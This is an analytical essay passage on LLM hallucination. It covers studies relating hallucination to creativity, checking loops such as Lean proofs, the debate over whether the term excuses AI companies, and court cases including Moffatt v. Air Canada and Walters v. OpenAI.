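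Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination using three scoring methods, which gave 189 correlations across the models. Of the 23 that passed all their statistical tests, 22 were negative, meaning that models with higher imagination scores tended to hallucinate less. They conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

Part of this result comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. Only six of the 22 correlations use the raw scores. Another nine use imagination scores multiplied by a support check, so that an invention outside the limits earned little or no credit. The other seven also subtract part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, which would make the two look opposed even if they were unrelated. The 22 correlations cover only nine different pairings, because most pairings were scored in more than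 one way.

Even the raw scores give some credit for staying within the limits, though the researchers kept those signals separate from the ones they counted as hallucination. They describe the strongest pairings as "a single operation read from two sides". A model that keeps to the fact sheet does well on grounded storytelling and avoids unsupported detail, more or less by definition. If creativity means being both new and fitting, some overlap is hard to avoid because any proper score has to measure fit, but the negative correlations then partly follow from that definition.

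The controls weaken the "antidote" further. Across all the tasks, the correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41. It shrank to −0.09 after adjusting for the models' general ability, so most of the link may only mean that better models do better at both. Tang and colleagues object that their measure of ability partly measures imagination, in which case the adjustment removes too much, and they note that all 22 negative correlations remained after it. Two people rated the same answers without seeing the machine's scores. Their ratings gave a correlation of only −0.14, with a margin of error from −0.37 to +0.11, which is compatible with no relationship.

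Temperature doesn't explain the negative link. In 43 of the models, the researchers compared a temperature of 0.85 with one of 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. The correlation was −0.33 at 0.85 and −0.72 at 0.

These results are weak evidence that imagination prevents hallucination, but they give some reason to doubt that imagination requires it. If it did, more imaginative models should hallucinate more, and there is hardly any sign of this. The only positive correlation barely passed the tests. However, comparing different models can't settle what would happen if developers suppressed hallucination in a single model. There is little evidence on that question beyond the small changes that Banerjee and colleagues found.

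### Guessing and checking

If Bown is right, adding a check should make a model more creative. Rhyme is a convenient test because a program can check it. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked three models for short Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme. Without a check, the best model, Claude 3.7, produced one valid poem in 26 attempts, and the other two produced none. The researchers then added a program that checked the rhymes and listed the errors for the model, which could try again up to 15 times. Claude 3.7 succeeded in 19 of 26 attempts, and the others in 11 and 9. The program checked only the rhymes, so the poems may still have been bad, and a failed rhyme isn't a false statement. But the check made more of the poems fit the task, which is half of what creativity requires.

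Scientific ideas are harder to check. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, built a system in which one model proposes hypotheses at a high temperature, a second criticises them using web search, and a third condenses the criticism into guidance for the next attempt. After eight rounds, an evaluator model rates what is left. Rodríguez Álvarez tested the system on two problems, removing salt from seawater and breaking a deadlock in parliament. When asked directly about the first, a model proposed moving seawater with electromagnetic fields, which would replace the pump but not remove the salt. The full system proposed trapping the water in ice-like crystals at 7°C, which separates it from the salt.

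Despite the title, the results support checking more than hallucination. With a single direct prompt, on average 14% of the hypotheses in a run were both highly novel and acceptable on measures such as feasibility and specificity. The full system reached 44%, while a much simpler one, in which the model reviewed and revised its own idea, reached 66%. A version without the prompts that pushed the generator towards distant fields combined disciplines in less unusual ways, but 56% of its hypotheses passed. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that speculation becomes useful only after criticism and filtering.

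These figures are only suggestive. The study was a secondary-school project with a small budget, and its 180 runs covered two problems, one in two versions. An AI model judged feasibility, and the novelty score depended on how far the wording differed from the simpler methods' wording. The full system also used far more computing than a direct prompt.

Mathematics has much stricter checks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on roughly one in eleven. Some of the results have proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The Simons Foundation's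 *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can rewrite a proof in Lean so that others don't have to check it by hand.

OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

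The results with Lean proofs are true, and they are new ideas in a strong sense. The theorem linking new statements to false ones doesn't cover these results, because they aren't arbitrary facts. The withdrawn manuscripts contained hallucinations in the narrow sense, false steps that the model presented as proof, and those steps ruined them.

A defender of the creativity claim could reply that the model must have tried many wrong arguments before finding the right ones. It very likely did, but a wrong argument that the model tries and discards isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense, because nobody presents it as fact. The creativity claim is much more plausible if it says that new ideas depend on freedom to guess, which is also the version that fits Altman's feedback loop.

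Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. A chemist can test for copper in an afternoon, but a new drug takes years of trials, and no program can certify the plot of a novel. Where checking is slow or expensive, a model can produce guesses much faster than people can check them, so it matters a good deal whether the model labels them as guesses.

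## Does calling hallucination a feature excuse the makers?

Critics have complained since early 2023 that talk of hallucination excuses AI companies too easily. They say it makes errors seem normal, shifts blame to the chatbot or its user, and lets companies defend a product as creative when they sell it for answers. Most of these critics object to the word "hallucination", not to the claim that hallucination is a feature. The two objections are easy to confuse, but they partly conflict.

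### The word and the claim

In *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are*, Naomi Klein (2023), a journalist and critic of corporate power, asked why the industry calls a chatbot's errors hallucinations: "Why not algorithmic junk? Or glitches?" She argued that the word feeds "the sector's most cherished mythology", since a thing that hallucinates presumably has a mind. Her essay, published on 8 May 2023, criticizes the word and can't be a reply to Altman's Dreamforce remarks or Karpathy's post, which came four and seven months later.

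The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had attacked the word a month earlier, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). In medicine, they point out, a hallucination is a sign that something has gone wrong with the patient. When ChatGPT gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion, nothing has gone wrong with the program, because its makers designed it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its data runs out. (Here they disagree with Klein, since a glitch is a malfunction too.)

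Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care what the truth is. One objection is that a program can't care about anything. Bergstrom and Ogbunu reply that the necessary intent can be the makers', if they design a chatbot to impress people without taking care that it is right. This puts the responsibility on the company, but it also means that whether the word fits depends on what the company did. It fits a chatbot whose makers wanted only a convincing tone much better than one whose makers trained it to answer "I don't know". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think none of these mental metaphors helps anyone understand the mistakes.

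The "bullshit" diagnosis is close to Karpathy's, though ruder. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, whose writers had argued for the same term in a 2024 paper, describes ChatGPT as "bullshitting even when it says true things". Karpathy's "hallucination is all LLMs do" likewise covers true outputs as well as false ones.

Pearson wrote that the narrow sense of "hallucination" has an "exculpatory function", because it presents false output as an exception to a generally accurate report of the world. The remedy Pearson proposed was the wide sense, the very one in which Karpathy called hallucination a model's greatest feature. (Pearson also doubted that anyone had chosen the word to protect companies, since computer scientists coined it decades before there were chatbots to sell.)

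Anyone who dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes errors look like rare accidents should agree with the first half of Karpathy's post. The objection to calling hallucination a feature is different, namely that it makes errors sound welcome.

### Who gets the blame

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, made the charge about blame most directly. In the university's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, he wrote that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook", because it shifts blame to the AI and presents a predictable failure as an "almost charmingly human-like quirk". The essay in Scientific American adds that treating programs as agents may take blame away from their users as well as their programmers. Both pieces criticize the word, but Marwala's complaint that it makes a failure seem charming would also be a fair objection to calling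 hallucination a feature.

Untangled's *AI isn't 'hallucinating.' We are*, a May 2023 newsletter essay that also criticizes the word "hallucination", draws on two older ideas. In 1995 the technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum wrote that people blame the computer because they treat it as a person, and that it then serves as a "stopgap" for whoever should be accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite case, in which a person near an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly control, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. For example, when Bing's chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose, many commentators said Roose had pushed it too far.

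Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested one of these psychological claims on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. Each student read a story in which "Dr. A.I.", a language model from the company Health A.I., recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one died. For 57 students, the story described the program as an agent that "tried to provide" accurate advice and "made an error". The other 65 read that the company had created the program and that a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

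| Average rating | Program as agent | Program as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Program | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average ratings barely differ, and the company's is slightly higher in the version that was expected to lower it. Petersen and Almor caution that averages mean little here, because many ratings were exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that suits such data and accounted for each student's reported experience of AI. In that analysis, students held the company less responsible when the story made the program the agent (p = 0.036), and the effect was stronger among those with more experience. Students with little experience also held the program more responsible in that version (p = 0.032 for the difference between the groups).

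Petersen and Almor conclude that describing AI as an agent is dangerous, because even experienced people may then fail to hold companies accountable. The evidence is thin. Both results have p-values only just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 and don't appear in the raw averages, and "experienced" is relative in a group whose median self-rated experience was 10 out of 100. The two stories also differed in more than grammar, since the second mentions the company sooner and more often. Neither story used the word "hallucination", so the experiment didn't test the effect of that word or of calling hallucination a feature.

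People can blame an AI more without blaming the company behind it less. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by a researcher named Joo, who showed people real cases, such as software that attached racist tags to photos. Participants blamed the AI considerably more if they thought its mind was human-like. When Joo asked them to divide the blame, they gave the company a smaller share. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less than before. On this evidence, a company benefits mainly when someone has to split a fixed amount, as when a court divides damages.

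Dropping the word "hallucination" probably wouldn't change much. Freire, Nahon and colleagues note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that even a plain verb such as "says" can lead readers to see a program as a speaker with intentions.

### Poems and search results

Emily Bender objects to the products, not to the word "hallucination" or the claim that it is a feature. She told O'Brien that the problem is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". She granted that language models are good at mimicking contracts, television scripts and sonnets. The problem arises when a company offers the same technology as a source of facts.

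This is the most serious charge, because it holds even if Karpathy and Altman were right about creativity. A program's ability to write good sonnets doesn't justify selling it as a source of medical advice. Bender overstated her case when she said that correct output is correct "by chance", since models get well-documented facts right quite reliably. But she also predicted that better models would still fail, probably on more obscure matters where readers are less likely to notice, and that fits the errors models make about the birthdays of little-known people.

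Google is the obvious company to test the charge on, since it made its name by helping people find information. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called hallucinations "expected" and said nobody in the field had solved them, as Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2024 Google announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, answers written by a language model that appear with the ordinary search results. The next day Pichai gave an interview to Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge for the podcast Decoder.

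Patel had noticed a bad answer in Google's demonstration. A user wanted to fix a film camera, and the highlighted advice was to open the back, which would ruin the film. Pichai replied that experts had reviewed the answer and found it acceptable, and that it made sense if the pictures weren't that valuable. Later Patel pointed out that the companies' demonstrations all carried the line "Check this info", and suggested that the technology would be ready when it no longer needed that line. Pichai answered that hallucination was an unsolved problem. "In some ways, it's an inherent feature", he said. "It's what makes these models very creative." His example was a poem about Thomas Jefferson in the style of Patel.

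Pichai added that language models "aren't necessarily the best approach to always get at factuality", which was why Google was grounding them in its search results. Like Karpathy, he credited the model with creativity and left accuracy to the product around it. That explains why a model gets things wrong, but Patel had asked when he could trust the answers, and a model's ability to write a poem about Jefferson doesn't address that. Here, the criticism that calling hallucination a feature excuses the makers is justified.

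Pichai wasn't excusing the AI answers about putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, because the fuss about them hadn't started when he made the remark. The Verge published the interview on 20 May, according to the listing by Culpepper (2024) in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search*, and the posts about those answers that Digital Trends collected are dated 22 and 23 May. Some later coverage made the remark look like an excuse. 80 Level's *Google's CEO Doesn't Know When Its AI Will Stop Hallucinating* set it beside the AI Overview that advised using glue to keep the cheese on pizza.

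Google did not defend the errors as creativity when it explained them at the end of the month in *AI Overviews*. It wrote that accuracy is "paramount in Search" and that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate. It blamed satire, joking forum posts and a shortage of serious web pages about eating rocks. It also mentioned "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", which puts a little of the blame on users. Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting satire and forum posts as sources, and that it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news.

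Google's denial relies on defining hallucination as making something up. It doesn't matter to a user whether the model invented the advice to eat rocks or took it from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Google's explanation also rules out the creativity defence, because these errors came from copying. Karpathy's ideal search engine, which never invents anything, could have returned the same joke.

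Karpathy and Altman have a better defence than Pichai. Karpathy said the problem was the assistant's and should be fixed, and Altman wanted models that are factual when users want facts. Neither told users to put up with false answers. But the distinction between model and assistant is a much weaker excuse for OpenAI, which made and sold both, than for a company that makes only the model.

### From "inherent" to "excusable"

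Pichai's word "inherent" could suggest that a company isn't to blame for errors that nobody knows how to prevent, though he didn't draw that conclusion. Nissenbaum described an older version of this reasoning, which she called the problem of bugs. If everyone accepts that software has bugs, nobody has to answer for them. *Untangled* counters that industries where errors have serious consequences, such as car and aircraft manufacturing, have mostly proved this wrong.

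Calling hallucination a feature doesn't excuse the makers, even if the errors really are inherent. A chainsaw inherently cuts whatever touches its chain, and people buy it for that reason. The manufacturer still has to fit a guard and warn the buyer, and it can't sell the saw as a toy.

Knowing about a risk can even increase the blame. Untangled quotes Nissenbaum's summary of the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people act recklessly if they foresee harm as likely and do nothing to prevent it, and negligently if they carelessly fail to consider it. A company whose chief executive has called hallucinations "expected" can't claim that it never considered them. That doesn't show that Google was reckless, because it grounded its answers in search results and tested them before the launch. The dispute is about whether those precautions were enough for a service that handles billions of searches.

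If hallucination is inherent to language models, it would be unfair to blame companies for failing to eliminate it. But companies partly choose how many errors their models make. They can train a model to abstain more often, and they can decide which questions it should not answer, as Google did with hard news.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on regulation in Europe and the United States, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) also call hallucination an "inherent feature" of language models, and they treat this as a reason for better rules. They warn of what they call the accuracy paradox: as a system becomes more accurate, it seems more authoritative, so people check it less and the remaining errors can do more damage. If they are right, a company's duty to warn doesn't shrink in proportion to its system's error rate.

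But warnings cost a company very little, and they leave the checking to users, who may then be blamed for the model's errors. Courts have begun to decide how much a warning protects the company.

### In court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after he had travelled, but linked to a page that contradicted this, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) quotes the tribunal's finding that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot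 was accurate".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called that "a remarkable submission" (passage reproduced by Low, 2024), and rejected the airline's attempt to blame the machine.

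*Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia, had the opposite outcome. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, wanted a summary of the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a second conversation he supplied only a web address, which that version of ChatGPT couldn't open. It first replied that it had no access to the internet. After Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, of embezzling its money.

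Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, as the ABA Journal reported. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown negligence or "actual malice" by OpenAI, the latter meaning that it knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He also had no damages to recover.

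Riehl had several reasons to doubt the output. He sat on the foundation's board, he had the real complaint, and a line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

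OpenAI's brief contains an argument close to the creativity claim. Its expert witness, Christopher Jules White, traced hallucinations to the "generative nature" of language models. White said that stepping in to check their output as they produce it would take away much of what makes them useful, such as "generating never-before-seen content in seconds". As Tedone describes them, none of the three grounds depends on that argument. The argument also fits the case poorly, because Riehl wanted a summary of an existing document, and a summary shouldn't add material that isn't in the original.

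The two decisions don't contradict each other. Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT and Walters lost nothing. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation and Walters's was for defamation. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, where customers can reasonably expect it to be right. OpenAI offered a general-purpose program with repeated warnings.

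The warnings helped OpenAI because a false statement damages a reputation only if somebody believes it. But the warnings went to Riehl, not Walters, and would not have protected Walters if a more careless reader had ignored them and repeated the story. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI and stop checking what it produces.

Google fared worse in two rulings in 2026. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) reports that a Munich court held in June that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them. The court's reasoning was much the same as the Canadian tribunal's, and the ruling concerns the product Google had just announced when Pichai called hallucination an inherent feature. A few days later, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability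 For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that Google was challenging the decision.

On 24 July Google also failed to get an American court to dismiss a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling lets the case go ahead but doesn't find Google liable. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, in which the chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". If that theory rests on the chatbot's own output, Starbuck will have to persuade the court to believe what the chatbot generated about Google, even though he is suing because its output about him was false.
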